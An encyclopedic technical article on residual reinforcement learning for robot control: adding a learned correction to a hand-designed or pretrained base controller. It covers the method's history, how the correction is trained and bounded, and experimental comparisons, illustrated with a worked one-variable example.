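# Residual reinforcement learning: adding a learned correction to a human-designed controller

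## What problem does residual reinforcement learning address?

Residual reinforcement learning is a method for controlling machines, mostly robots, in which the machine executes the sum of the outputs of a fixed controller and a learned policy. An engineer usually designs the fixed part, called the base controller. The learned part, called the residual, is a correction that a computer learns by trial and error. *Res-HIL* (2026), a paper on dexterous robot manipulation, still defines the method this way, although the base is now often a trained policy.

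The method draws on control engineering and on machine learning, and the reason for combining them lies in what each does badly alone.

### Feedback control and the forces it leaves out

A machine's state is the set of numbers that describe it at a given moment, such as the angles and speeds of an arm's joints. A feedback controller measures the state, compares it with the intended state and issues a command that depends on the difference, called the error. The simplest useful kind is a proportional controller, which multiplies the error by a constant, called the gain, to get the command. Stability means that the machine returns to its intended state, or stays near it, after a disturbance. Engineers usually secure stability before they pursue speed or accuracy, because an unstable machine can wreck equipment and injure people, as Kretchmar (2000) points out in *A Synthesis of Reinforcement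 Learning and Robust Control Theory*.

A system with a single number for its state is enough to show how this works and where it falls short. Let x be a position error, with 0 as the target, and let it change at each step according to

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + d

where u is the control and d is a push that the designer left out of the model. The base controller is u = −0.5x, a proportional controller with a gain of 0.5. If d is zero, the error halves at every step and the system is stable.

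When d = 0.2, substituting the controller gives x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + 0.2. At rest, x = 0.5x + 0.2, so x = 0.4. There, the controller's command of −0.2 cancels the push of +0.2. Subtracting 0.4 from both sides of the first equation shows that the distance from 0.4 halves at each step, so the system is stable but settles at 0.4 instead of at its target.

Raising the gain k reduces the resting error, d/k, but the system is stable only while k is between 0 and 2, so the error always stays above 0.1. When k is near 2, x also oscillates around its resting point for a long time. An engineer who suspected a constant push would remove the offset without machine learning, by adding an integral term, a part of the command that accumulates past errors. The example becomes interesting when d is less regular, such as a force that depends on where a gripper touches an object and how the object then moves.

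Contact and friction forces are the main difficulty in assembly work. *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control* (Johannink, Bahl and colleagues, 2018) separates the state of the robot from the state of the objects around it. Ordinary rigid-body mechanics describes fairly well how the robot responds to its own motors and how an object moves by itself. How the robot moves an object depends mainly on contact and friction, and designers usually do not know this part of the dynamics. Even a reasonable contact model needs physical parameters that are very hard to measure. Engineers therefore end up tuning by hand, which can cost nearly as much as the robot.

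A second obstacle is that a feedback controller needs a desired value to compute an error, but some goals specify only a final condition, such as a block ending up in a gap with its neighbours still standing.

A controller can fail when the physics differs from what it was designed for. *Residual Policy Learning* (Silver, Allen and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a simulated robot pushes a block across a table to a target, using a controller written for a block with high friction. When the friction coefficient drops from 1.0 to 0.18, the same controller pushes the block off the table.

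Newer robots still have trouble with contact. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI*, a survey of the field, that a camera image can show an object's shape but leave its mass, friction and state of contact uncertain. According to Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, today's large robot models can already reach, grasp and carry, but they tend to fail at the final contact, where errors of millimetres or degrees determine whether the task succeeds. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) uses residual learning for that stage, on the grounds that small position errors and contact forces are hard to model accurately but a robot can learn to handle them through real interaction.

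### Learning from trials, and what the trials cost

Reinforcement learning can work without the model. A policy is a rule that maps what the machine observes to an action. After each action, the machine receives a reward, which is a numerical score for the result. The return is the sum of rewards from the current step onwards, usually with a discount factor that makes later rewards count less. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the expected return.

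In the example, the reward could be −x², so larger errors receive lower rewards, with a discount factor of 0.9 per step. Resting at x = 0.4 gives a reward of −0.16 at every step, for a return of −0.16/(1 − 0.9) = −1.6, compared with a return of 0 for resting at x = 0.

Many algorithms also train a critic, a learned estimate of the return that follows from an action in a given state. Suppose the machine, at rest at 0.4, applies an extra push of −0.2 for one step, then goes back to the base controller. The error drops to 0.2, then rises through 0.3 and 0.35 towards 0.4. The return is about −1.38, better than the −1.6 without the push. A critic fitted to enough such trials gives the extra push a higher value, and the algorithm shifts the policy towards it without anyone having to measure d or write an equation for it.

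To learn, the machine has to try actions whose results are not yet known. This is called exploration, and it is expensive on physical equipment. A policy that starts from random settings might begin with u = +0.5x, which pushes away from the target. From x = 1, with the push of 0.2 still acting, the error reaches about 80 after ten steps. In a simulation this does no damage. Kretchmar gives the example of a controller for a helicopter rotor, which might crash thousands or even tens of thousands of helicopters before it found a stable way to fly. Even in everyday tasks, Gao and colleagues note, real attempts use time, equipment, energy and human supervision, and a failure can damage an object or leave the robot somewhere it cannot continue from.

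The amount of data needed is a separate problem, even where crashes are harmless. In another task from Silver and colleagues, a simulated robot must pick up a hook and use it to drag a block that is out of reach. The robot is rewarded only when the block arrives at its target. Random movements almost never achieve this, so nearly every trial earns the same score and the algorithm has almost nothing to distinguish good actions from bad ones. In 2018 Silver and colleagues judged the task to be beyond deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks. Yet they found it relatively straightforward to hand-write a controller that performed the task perfectly in simulation, as long as the object was a simple block and the table was flat.

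### Adding a correction to the controller

Residual reinforcement learning keeps the hand-written controller and asks learning only for what is missing:

combined action = base action + residual

In the example, the control becomes u = −0.5x + r, where r is the residual. Setting r = −0.2 cancels the push, so x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) and the error goes to 0.

| Step | Error x, base controller alone | Error x, with a residual of −0.2 |
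|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.550 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.475 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.401 | 0.001 |

Here the algorithm only has to find one number, while a policy trained from scratch would also have to learn to push against the error. If the residual starts at zero, the machine behaves exactly as it did with the human-designed controller alone until training begins.

The case for the method has changed little since 2018. *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* (2026) argues that the baseline controller handles most of the dynamics and learning covers the unmodelled remainder, which makes training data-efficient and exploration safe. The example alone makes the claim about data plausible, but the claim about safety needs a condition, because simply adding a correction does not limit its size. A residual of +0.8x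 would make the combined action +0.3x, and the error would then grow by at least 30 per cent a step.

Johannink and colleagues divide the work between the human-designed controller and the learned policy according to the reward, which they write as f(robot state) + g(object state). In their main task, a robot arm has to insert a block between two others that stand on a table. The f term rewards moving the gripper into the gap, which is ordinary position control, and the g term rewards keeping the standing blocks upright and in place. The controller is meant to increase f, and the learned policy is meant to increase g. These tasks cannot be fully separated, because the robot affects the blocks only through its own movement, so any correction made for the sake of the blocks also changes the gripper's path. The learned policy therefore observes both the robot and the objects, and the algorithm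 optimises the whole sum.

Silver and colleagues take a broader view of what the base controller contributes. If it is nearly perfect, the residual is a small correction. If it is poor, they treat its actions as "hints" that guide exploration. They regard most problems as lying between these extremes. A poor base controller may solve very little of the task but still help by bringing the robot near the hook or the block often enough to receive some reward. This benefit is different from good starting performance, and a controller could provide one without the other.

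### Where the idea came from

Adding a learned command to a designed one is a much older idea than the name "residual reinforcement learning". Guo and colleagues trace it to feedback-error learning, which they date to 1988, but Kawato, Furukawa and Suzuki had published the scheme a year earlier in *A Hierarchical Neural-Network Model for Control and Learning of Voluntary Movement* (1987). They were trying to explain how the brain learns to move a limb, and they tested their model on a simulated robot arm with three joints. The torque at each joint was the sum of the torques from a conventional feedback controller and a neural network. All the network's weights started at zero, so at first the feedback controller supplied all the torque.

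The network used the feedback controller's output as its training error. In the one-number system above, a learned command w would start at zero and change at each step by a small fraction of the feedback command −0.5x. It keeps falling while x is positive and stops changing only when x = 0, at which point w = −0.2. For a constant push, this amounts to the integral term that an engineer would have added anyway, but a network that receives the desired trajectory as input can learn a different torque for each phase of a movement.

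Kawato and colleagues had the arm repeat a 30-second movement 40 times. After 20 minutes of simulated practice, the network supplied nearly all the torque and the feedback controller very little, and the arm could also follow a different movement about twice as fast. With a weaker feedback controller, the network's weights diverged, and learning succeeded only after the researchers halved the speed of the training movement. Gomi and Kawato (1993), in *Neural Network Control for a Closed-Loop System Using Feedback-Error-Learning*, report that later work applied the method to a real industrial arm, a PUMA. They extended the scheme to learned feedback control and kept a conventional controller in place to guarantee stability while the network learned.

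This scheme used no reward or exploration, so it was not reinforcement learning. It needed neither because the feedback command already gave the direction of the correction. The scheme therefore suits tasks where the goal is to remove the controller's own error. It doesn't help when the goal is to keep a neighbouring block upright and the controller computes no error for that block.

Around 2000, researchers at Colorado State University began using reinforcement learning to correct an existing controller. They started with a robust controller, which engineers design to remain stable across a range of machines resembling their model, making it somewhat cautious. Kretchmar placed a neural network in parallel with this controller and added the two commands. Kretchmar gave two reasons for keeping the original controller. An operator could switch the network off and still have a working machine,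 and training would start from good performance instead of very poor performance.

Kretchmar's first test used almost the system described above, x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k), with a gain of 0.1, no push, and a target that jumped at random. Over ten simulated seconds, the sum of squared errors was 33.20 with the controller alone and 11.73 with the trained network added. The improvement is less impressive than it looks because Kretchmar deliberately chose a weak controller; the optimal gain was 1. Anderson, Young and colleagues report a fairer test in *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Static and Dynamic Stability*, using a simulated distillation column whose control variables interact in complicated ways. Adding learning to the robust controller reduced the squared error from 0.286 to 0.243, or 15 per cent.

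The Colorado group cared most about stability during training. *Robust reinforcement learning control with static and dynamic stability* (Kretchmar, Young and colleagues, 2001) restricted how the network could change, so that the system would provably remain stable throughout. Without the restrictions, the system was unstable for a period before it reached its final performance.

Two groups independently published the idea in December 2018. Johannink and colleagues, at Siemens, Berkeley and Hamburg, gave it its present name, residual reinforcement learning, and used it to train a real robot arm. Silver and colleagues, at MIT, called it residual policy learning, tested it on six simulated tasks and described the other paper as concurrent work. Both groups applied deep reinforcement learning to tasks with a lot of contact, whereas the Colorado tests had involved positioning and process control.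 Neither method included the Colorado restrictions on how the network may change. Johannink and colleagues note that a well-designed base controller makes the robot's own errors die away, but their argument holds only if one ignores the learned correction.

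## How is the learned correction trained?

Both groups that published the method in 2018 trained the correction using existing reinforcement learning algorithms with almost no changes. This was possible because adding a fixed controller to a reinforcement learning problem still leaves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

### The base controller as part of the environment

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning problem as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a discount factor and a transition function T(s, a, s'), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s'. Silver and colleagues leave everything but the transition function as it was, and replace that with

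T(s, base(s) + a, s')

where base(s) is the base controller's action and a now stands for the residual. This is the residual decision process. The algorithm chooses a, the base controller adds its own action, and the machine moves to a new state. The base controller plays the same part here as the motors or the friction on the table, since it helps determine what follows from a given choice of a.

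In the running example, with u = −0.5x + r, the system becomes

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + r(t) + 0.2

A constant r only shifts the point where this system settles.

The substitution needs care in two cases. A controller with an integral term accumulates past errors, so the state has to include their running total. If the reward penalizes motor effort, the penalty has to apply to the combined action, or the new problem will have a different best solution from the old one.

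Otherwise, any reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions can train the correction. Silver and colleagues used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which trains a policy and a critic together. Johannink and colleagues used TD3, a later refinement of DDPG, because they had found it stable and data-efficient. *Policy Decorator* (Yuan, Mu and colleagues, 2024) mainly used soft actor-critic (SAC), but its method also worked with proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

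The choice of algorithm affects how many trials training needs. DDPG, TD3 and SAC are off-policy algorithms, so they can keep learning from trials that earlier versions of the policy produced. PPO needs fresh trials for each round of updates. Ankile, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies*, using a simulated task in which two robot arms put a lid on a box. Their off-policy method converged after about 200,000 steps, while residual training with PPO took 40 million.

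### Why the base controller can be any program

The residual policy is a neural network f with adjustable weights θ. Training changes the weights in the direction that raises the expected return, and the gradient gives that direction. The combined policy is base(s) + f(s), and the base term does not contain θ. Its derivative with respect to θ is therefore zero:

∇θ [base(s) + f(s)] = ∇θ f(s)

DDPG computes the policy's gradient by multiplying the derivative of the critic's value with respect to the action by the derivative of the action with respect to the residual network's weights. These derivatives come from the critic and residual networks, respectively, so training doesn't require differentiating the base controller.

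Silver and colleagues used this freedom. One of their base controllers was a planner that searched over a small set of discrete moves. Another was a table of 500 states and their actions, which returned the action for the state nearest the current one. Yuan and colleagues used an imitation policy, which is trained to copy recorded demonstrations. Their policy first picks one of several clusters of actions, and gradients cannot pass through that step.

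The base controller still influences what the algorithm learns, but it does so through the data. Suppose the residual in the running example is a single constant r. The resting point is then (0.2 + r)/0.5 = 0.4 + 2r, where the factor of 2 comes from the base controller's gain of 0.5. If the cost is the square of the resting error, (0.4 + 2r)², its derivative with respect to r is 4(0.4 + 2r). Gradient steps of size 0.05, starting from r = 0, then give:

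| Update | Residual r | Resting point | Derivative of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.400 | 1.600 |
| 1 | −0.080 | 0.240 | 0.960 |
| 2 | −0.128 | 0.144 | 0.576 |
| 3 | −0.157 | 0.086 | 0.346 |
| 10 | −0.199 | 0.002 | 0.010 |

Each update removes 40 per cent of the remaining error, and r approaches −0.2.

An algorithm without access to these equations can estimate the derivative from trials. With r = 0.01 the system settles at 0.42, and with r = −0.01 it settles at 0.38. The squares are 0.1764 and 0.1444, and their difference divided by the 0.02 difference in r is 1.6, as in the first row. This estimate includes the effect of the base controller's gain, but computing it doesn't require reading the controller's code. A critic provides the same kind of information from many unsystematic trials.

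### One pass through the training loop

Johannink and colleagues describe the training procedure as a loop. Here is one pass through it, with the running example at rest at 0.4 and an untrained residual policy.

1. Observe the state, x = 0.4.
2. Compute both actions. The base controller gives −0.2 and the residual policy gives 0.
3. Add random exploration noise to the residual. If the noise is −0.1, the residual becomes −0.1.
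4. Execute the sum, −0.3. The new error is 0.4 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.3.
5. Store the transition in the replay buffer, a memory of past steps: state 0.4, residual −0.1, reward −0.16, next state 0.3.
6. Draw a random batch of transitions from the buffer and use it to update the critic and the policy.

The algorithm updates the critic by moving its estimate for each stored transition towards a target, which is the reward plus the discounted value of continuing from the next state. Suppose the critic already has the correct value for continuing from 0.3 with the base controller alone, about −1.47. The target is then −0.16 + 0.9 × (−1.47), or about −1.48. With no extra push, the target would be lower, at −1.6, so the policy update shifts the network's output at x = 0.4 in the negative direction.

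Batches are drawn at random because successive steps of a trial are similar, and a network trained on them in order would overfit to the most recent ones. DDPG and TD3 need added noise to explore because their policies always give the same output for the same state. A SAC policy outputs a probability distribution and samples the residual from it, so it explores without added noise.

Other standard reinforcement learning tools also work here. Silver and colleagues added hindsight experience replay, which relabels a failed trial as a success at reaching wherever the block ended up. The algorithm can then learn from failed trials before the robot has ever hit the real target.

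### Should the critic score the residual or the sum?

In step 5, Johannink and colleagues store the residual, so their critic estimates the return for a state and a residual. The alternative is to store the combined action and have the critic score that. Dodeja, Schmeckpeper and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Residual Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, adapted SAC to the second approach. Let R be the reward, γ the discount factor, s' the next state, b' the base action there, and r' the residual that the current policy draws there. The two critics have these targets:

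residual alone: y = R + γ [Q(s', r') − α log π(r' | s')]

combined action: y = R + γ [Q(s', b' + r') − α log π(r' | s')]

Q is the critic's estimate. SAC trains two critics and uses the lower estimate. The bracket drops out at the end of a trial. The logarithm term is SAC's bonus for variety, where π(r' | s') is the probability density the policy gives to r' and α sets the bonus's weight. The policy update then raises the sum of the same bonus and either Q(s, r) or Q(s, b + r).

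If the base controller always responds to a state in the same way, the state determines b and both critics have the same information. They differ when the base acts randomly. Suppose that at x = 0.4 the base outputs either −0.4 or 0 with equal probability, and the residual is −0.2. The next error is 0 in the first case and 0.4 in the second. A critic that scores the residual alone has one entry for both outcomes and can only learn their average, while a critic that scores the sum can learn each outcome because it has separate entries for −0.6 and −0.2.

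In principle, the average is still the correct expected return for a policy that cannot observe the base action. But the randomness of the base can obscure the effect of a small residual, so the critic needs far more data to detect it. Dodeja and colleagues tested this on a simulated block-lifting task. Both critics worked with a deterministic base, but only the combined-action critic worked with a random one. This result is consistent with the argument, though they ran the comparison on only one task.

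Yuan and colleagues also tried giving the critic the base action and the residual as separate inputs, but found that giving it their sum worked best. Although the pair contains more information, the machine responds only to the sum, so a critic that receives the pair has to learn from data that a base action of −0.4 with a residual of −0.2 has the same effect as a base action of 0 with a residual of −0.6.

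A critic that scores the sum of the base action and the residual needs the base action in the next state to compute each target. Ankile and colleagues store that action in the replay buffer to avoid running a large base policy again at every update. They also draw half of each training batch from human demonstrations, which contain no residuals but can still train the critic because it scores whole actions.

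### What the residual policy observes

A combined-action critic does not give the policy access to the base action. In the random example above, the best single residual is −0.4, which leaves an error of 0.2 in one direction or the other. A policy that receives the base action as an input can output −0.2 when the base action is −0.4 and −0.6 when it is 0, reaching the target both times.

For this reason Ankile and colleagues give the base action to the residual policy, as does *Residual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (Alakuijala, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, 2021). Dodeja and colleagues give the base action only to the critic. Yuan and colleagues tried both and found that the observation alone usually worked better, even though one of their two main base policies is stochastic. Nobody has explained the disagreement. Extra inputs give a small network more to fit, and they may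 not help enough to justify this when the base policy's action varies little from one draw to the next.

When the base is a hand-designed controller, the designer must also choose which base action to show the policy. *SwingRL* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a correction for a robot that lowers a load on four cables onto upright steel pins in wind. The base is a conventional controller that damps the swing. Its raw command passes through a speed limit, a smoothing step and a gate that slows the descent while the load is misaligned. *SwingRL* adds the residual before these steps, so the limits apply to the sum. It shows the policy the action that the base alone would have produced after these steps, because that is the motion the policy is correcting.

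The theory also requires a complete state, which noisy or late sensors don't provide. In one version of their hook task, Silver and colleagues added random errors to the measured positions of the hook and the block, and gave the policy the previous observation along with the current one. Processing each observation separately and averaging the resulting features worked better than feeding both into the network together. Averaging suits this kind of noise because the mean of two independent readings has half the variance of one.

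When sensor readings arrive late, the learned policy needs a longer memory. In the cable task, camera frames arrive up to two control steps late during training, and the simulation eventually drops as many as half of them. Wang and colleagues use a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step, and feed it the last eight observations, or 0.8 seconds. Each observation includes the previous step's correction, whose effect on the load may not be visible to the cameras yet. A separate learned model uses the last frame and the commands sent since then to estimate where the load is now. Both the network and the base controller use this estimate. Without it, part of the correction would have to compensate for commands that the base controller computed from old images.

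### Starting from the base controller's performance

A neural network with random weights outputs arbitrary corrections, which can make a good controller perform badly before training begins. Silver and colleagues prevent this by setting the weights of the last layer to zero, so the correction starts at zero in every state. They leave the earlier layers random. If every layer started at zero, no signal would pass through the network, and training could only change a constant offset in its output.

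Freezing the base policy also preserves it as an exact fallback, so the learned correction can be switched off, as Kretchmar wanted. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026), which uses a robot with two 20-jointed hands, points out that retraining the base would destroy this fallback.

Starting the residual at zero protects performance only until the first policy update, because the policy is updated using a critic that is still random. If that critic happens to assign high values to positive residuals, a first step as large as the one in the table above, but in the wrong direction, would move r to +0.08 and the resting point from 0.4 to 0.56. Silver and colleagues therefore train the critic alone for a "burn in" period, until its training error falls below a threshold. Performance still dipped early in training, then recovered. A stricter threshold made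 the dip smaller but hardly changed how long the policy took to converge.

A low training error is weak evidence that a critic is ready. The critic's targets come partly from a copy of itself, so early on it may only have learned to match another untrained network. In *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) made this point and instead compared the critic's estimates with the returns that the base policy actually earned. When training began with an empty buffer, the gap between the two shrank briefly, then grew without recovering. The gap closed quickly and stayed small when they first stored transitions from the base policy acting alone. They normally stored 20,000 transitions. With none, training failed completely on the hardest of three simulated tasks, inserting a peg into a hole.

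When Ma and colleagues added random noise to the base actions during this collection phase, training on the peg task collapsed. They conclude that the critic should first learn the value of the base policy's own actions from this data, and that exploration can come later. Ankile and colleagues do add noise at this stage and still get good results, possibly because the demonstrations in their batches already give the critic a reference point. On a real mobile robot, *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026) started from only 500 to 600 transitions, taken from successful runs of the base policy in which a human operator took over when needed.

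Training the critic alone on the stored data brought no further gain and often slowed learning, contrary to what Ma and colleagues expected. The cause was an interaction between the near-zero start and SAC's bonus for variety. A policy that almost always outputs zero has a very narrow distribution, with a very high density at its centre. For a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.001, the logarithm of that density is about 6, and these logarithms add up across the robot's action components. The term −α log π is then a large negative number in every target, and the critic learns this number instead of the task's rewards. SAC can adjust α automatically to encourage a wider distribution, but a frozen policy's distribution cannot widen, so α keeps growing.

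Four times as much data did not solve the problem. Leaving the bonus out during the warm-up kept the critic's values realistic, but its targets changed when policy training began, which erased the benefit of the warm-up. DDPG has no such bonus, so these results are not evidence against the burn-in period that Silver and colleagues used, but they show that the same precaution can be harmful in another algorithm.

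### Scaling and bounding the correction

Exploration can also ruin a precise task later in training. Yuan and colleagues found that an unrestricted residual pushed the robot off course so often that it rarely succeeded, and with a reward only for success the algorithm then had nothing to learn from. They limit the residual with

r = α tanh(z)

where z is the network's raw output and α is now the residual bound, unrelated to the weight in SAC's bonus. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, so r always lies between −α and α. In the running example with α = 0.3, an output of z = −0.8 gives r ≈ −0.2, which cancels the push. With α = 0.1 the residual cannot get below −0.1, and the system cannot settle below 0.2.

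The right bound on the correction depends on the task. In units where the largest action is 1, Yuan and colleagues found that bounds between 0.03 and 0.1 gave similar final results for stacking a cube. For pushing a chair, the range was 0.1 to 0.5. Larger bounds generally slowed learning, and bounds that were too small lowered the final performance. Yuan and colleagues suggest starting near the typical size of the actions in the demonstrations.

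A robot's action often mixes quantities such as distances and angles, so a single numerical limit on the correction makes little sense without scaling. Alakuijala and colleagues scale each component by the standard deviation of the demonstrated actions, then multiply by a common factor chosen by trial. *ForceRFT* (2026) starts from physical limits of 1 millimetre and 0.5 degrees per axis. It divides each limit by the standard deviation of the actions on that axis, which gives a number without units, and uses the smallest of these numbers, capped at 0.1, as the bound for all axes. For example, a standard deviation of 20 millimetres along one axis would give 0.05 for that axis. *A New Quaternion-Joint Cable-Driven Redundant Manipulator Configuration* (2026) allows a far larger correction for a cable-driven arm, 20 millimetres per cable at each step, or about 28 per cent of the cable's range.

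Bounds can also enforce a specific rule. Wang and colleagues keep the vertical residual smaller than the normal descent speed, so the correction can slow the load's descent but not reverse it. Such bounds do not prove that the combined system is stable, because a small correction can still have the wrong sign.

Some methods discourage large residuals as well as forbidding them. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) describes one that subtracts a penalty proportional to the square of the residual from the policy's objective. It also clips the combined action to the range from −1 to 1. Clipping can make the residual that takes effect differ from the one the policy chose. Suppose the motor in the running example can deliver at most 0.3, the base action is −0.2 and the policy chooses a residual of −0.3. The motor executes −0.3 instead of −0.5, as if the residual had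 been −0.1. *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (2026), a proposal for robots that evaluate their own attempts, proposes recording the chosen residual of −0.3. If the buffer stored −0.1 instead, it would hold no example of what happens when the policy chooses −0.3, although the policy may keep choosing it.

A tight bound on the residual makes it harder for the critic to distinguish one residual from another. If the base action is around 1 and the residual is at most 0.1, two very different residuals produce nearly the same input to a critic that scores the sum of base action and residual. Ma and colleagues fixed this by giving the critic layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside each layer of a network to a standard mean and spread. This roughly doubled the critic's response to changes in the residual. Without it, training on the peg task failed almost entirely at all four bounds they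 tried, from 0.05 to 0.4. Normalising the policy network did not help, which fits their explanation, because the policy does not take the sum as input.

As a further protection, Yuan and colleagues phased in the residual. At each step the robot uses the correction with a probability that rises steadily from 0 to 1, and otherwise executes the base action alone. This phase lasted from 30,000 to 8 million steps, depending on the task and the base policy, and making it too short could cause training to fail completely. Ma and colleagues later found that learning was faster without the schedule once the critic had the base policy's data and layer normalisation. They regard the gradual introduction as a workaround for a bad critic. They tested only in simulation and with trained base policies, so the schedule may still be worth having on a real machine, where a few bad corrections can break something.

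## Does it do better than the controller alone, or than learning from scratch?

In most published experiments, a controller with a learned residual does better than both the controller alone and a policy trained from scratch. The margin depends heavily on how good the controller was to begin with, and in a few experiments, training the residual made a working controller perform worse.

### Inserting a block on a real robot

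Johannink and colleagues tested their block insertion task on a Sawyer, a seven-joint robot arm. The designed controller moved the gripper to the gap between the two standing blocks. The learned policy also received the vertical force on the gripper and the blocks' positions, which a camera system estimated.

With the standing blocks straight, the controller alone and the combined policy each succeeded in 20 of 20 trials. The researchers then randomly left each block straight or turned it 20 degrees either way before every trial. A turned block can obstruct the gap, so coming straight down no longer works reliably. The controller alone succeeded in 2 of 20 trials, and the combined policy in 15. The policy had learned to nudge the blocks into line on the way down, which is very hard to program by hand. Training took about 8,000 samples, or roughly three hours on the robot.

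Chance does not explain a difference this large, even with only 20 trials each. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 51 to 91 per cent for 15 successes in 20, and about 1 to 32 per cent for 2 in 20. Some of the gain may come from extra information, because the learned policy also received information about the blocks, while the controller used only the robot's own state.

Johannink and colleagues also trained the same algorithm without the controller. It learned more slowly and ended with a lower return, both on the robot and in simulation, where they repeated the training ten times. They say this is because it had to learn position control first. But they made this comparison with straight blocks, which the controller already handled every time. They don't report a result for learning alone with tilted blocks on the real robot, so there is nothing to compare with the 15 out of 20.

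In other simulated tests, they turned the blocks by up to 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees), added random noise to every command, or added a constant bias. As these disturbances grew, the controller's return fell, while the combined policy's return stayed roughly level. On the real robot they tested only the bias, and training still went well. A constant bias acts like the push of 0.2 in the running example, and an integral term would remove it too. The test shows that a residual can adapt to a bias, but the comparison is weak because the controller cannot adapt.

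Their last test used a simulator to save time on the robot. They fixed the standing blocks in place, trained a policy in simulation and used it as the base for residual learning on the real arm. The robot then solved the task in under 1,000 steps. Starting from the simulated policy also sped up ordinary reinforcement learning, so part of the speedup came from training in simulation. Each setting had only three training runs.

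### Six simulated tasks

Silver and colleagues covered more tasks, all in simulation, with five training runs per method. They compared the residual with the base controller alone and with the same learning algorithm, DDPG with hindsight experience replay, trained from scratch. Five of the six tasks have a success rate:

| Task | Controller alone | Residual, final | From scratch, final |
|---|---|---|---|
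| Push a block to a target | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Push a slippery block | 0.45 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Pick up a block and place it | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Drag a block with a hook, noisy sensors | 0.15 | 0.8 | about 0 |
| Drag varied objects with a hook over hidden bumps | 0.55 | just under 0.8 | no better than chance |

These figures are all approximate. In the last task, the object could be any of 100 shapes, including bowls and teddy bears. The policy received no information about the shape or the bumps, so it had to find a way of moving that worked for most of them. In one trial, the arm lifted the hook over obstacles and reached around the object at a wider angle than the original program did.

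Learning from scratch reached the same final score as the residual in all three tasks without a hook. In the two pushing tasks, it also took roughly the same number of steps to get there, but the residual improved sooner. In the first pushing task, the residual reached a success rate of 0.9 with about a tenth of the data that learning from scratch needed. In the one with the slippery block, it had learned to do the task after a million steps, when the policy trained from scratch was not yet touching the block. In the pick-and-place task, the residual also converged with about a tenth of the data. The amount of data the method saves can therefore depend on the level of performance required.

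Learning from scratch made no progress on the hook tasks within the training budget, and in the version with bumps, the gripper never touched the hook. The case for the base controller is therefore strongest in these tasks.

The comparison with the controllers needs more caution, because Silver and colleagues deliberately weakened some of them. For the pick-and-place task, they raised a working controller's gains until the arm oscillated. In the running example, a gain of 1.9 makes the distance from the resting point change sign at every step and shrink by only 10 per cent. A residual of +0.9x would bring the gain back to 1, but an engineer could make the same correction in a few minutes. The hook tasks are a fairer test because no simple adjustment to the controller would obviously solve them.

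In the sixth task, a robot arm pushed a cylinder, and Silver and colleagues measured reward instead of success rate. The base controller came from a learned model of the arm's dynamics, which took 15,500 simulated steps to train and query. Even with these steps added to its total, the residual converged faster than learning from scratch and reached about the same performance. A hand-written controller takes an engineer's time instead, which the learning curves leave out.

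In several tasks, the untrained critic caused an early dip in the success rate, to below that of the controller alone. Ma and colleagues explain why this matters more for a residual than for a policy trained from scratch. A new policy improves along with its critic and has no working behaviour to lose, whereas a residual starts with a competent controller, whose behaviour an inaccurate critic can ruin. On a real machine, the combined policy may therefore perform worse at first before it improves.

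### Why does the controller save data?

Silver and colleagues suggest three reasons why learning a correction could work better than learning from scratch: the policy starts from better performance, it explores more usefully, and the remaining problem may be easier to learn.

If the learned policy outputs zero at the start of training, the error settles at 0.4 with the base controller. Without the controller, x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.2, so an error of 1 grows to 3 in ten steps.

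Suppose exploration adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every action. With the controller, x varies around its resting point with a standard deviation of about 0.12, because the controller keeps shrinking earlier disturbances. Without the controller, the disturbances accumulate, so after 100 steps the standard deviation is 1.0 and x has also drifted by 20. A policy that explores around the controller therefore collects far more data near the target.

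Adding the controller also changes the learning problem. Suppose the policy can output only a constant. With the controller, x comes to rest at 0.4 + 2r for any constant r, so a slightly better r gives a slightly better return. Without the controller, x stays still only if the constant is exactly −0.2, and even at −0.19 it drifts away without limit. The problem with the controller is therefore much easier for a learning algorithm that improves a policy in small steps.

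To separate these reasons, Silver and colleagues added a baseline called "Expert Explore", which trains a complete policy from scratch but uses the controller to help it explore. At each training step, the robot takes the learned policy's action, the controller's action or a random one, in proportions that the researchers tuned. The finished policy runs without the controller. This baseline therefore gets some of the controller's exploration, but it doesn't start at the controller's performance or learn a correction.

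In the first pushing task, Expert Explore learned almost as fast as the residual, so better exploration probably explains most of the residual's speedup there. The gap was larger in the pick-and-place task. With the bumpy table, Expert Explore ended slightly above the controller's 0.55 but well below the residual. With noisy sensors, it achieved almost nothing until 5 million steps, while the residual quickly reached 0.8.

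Silver and colleagues think the noisy hook task is the best evidence that learning a residual is an easier problem. The controller succeeded only 15 per cent of the time, so it gave the residual little head start, and using the controller for exploration (Expert Explore) hardly helped. Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Expert Explore lacks both the residual's good starting point and its sum of two actions, so either could explain the gap between them. Silver and colleagues didn't run two experiments that would have helped separate these explanations: a residual that starts with random outputs, and a complete policy that starts by copying the controller.

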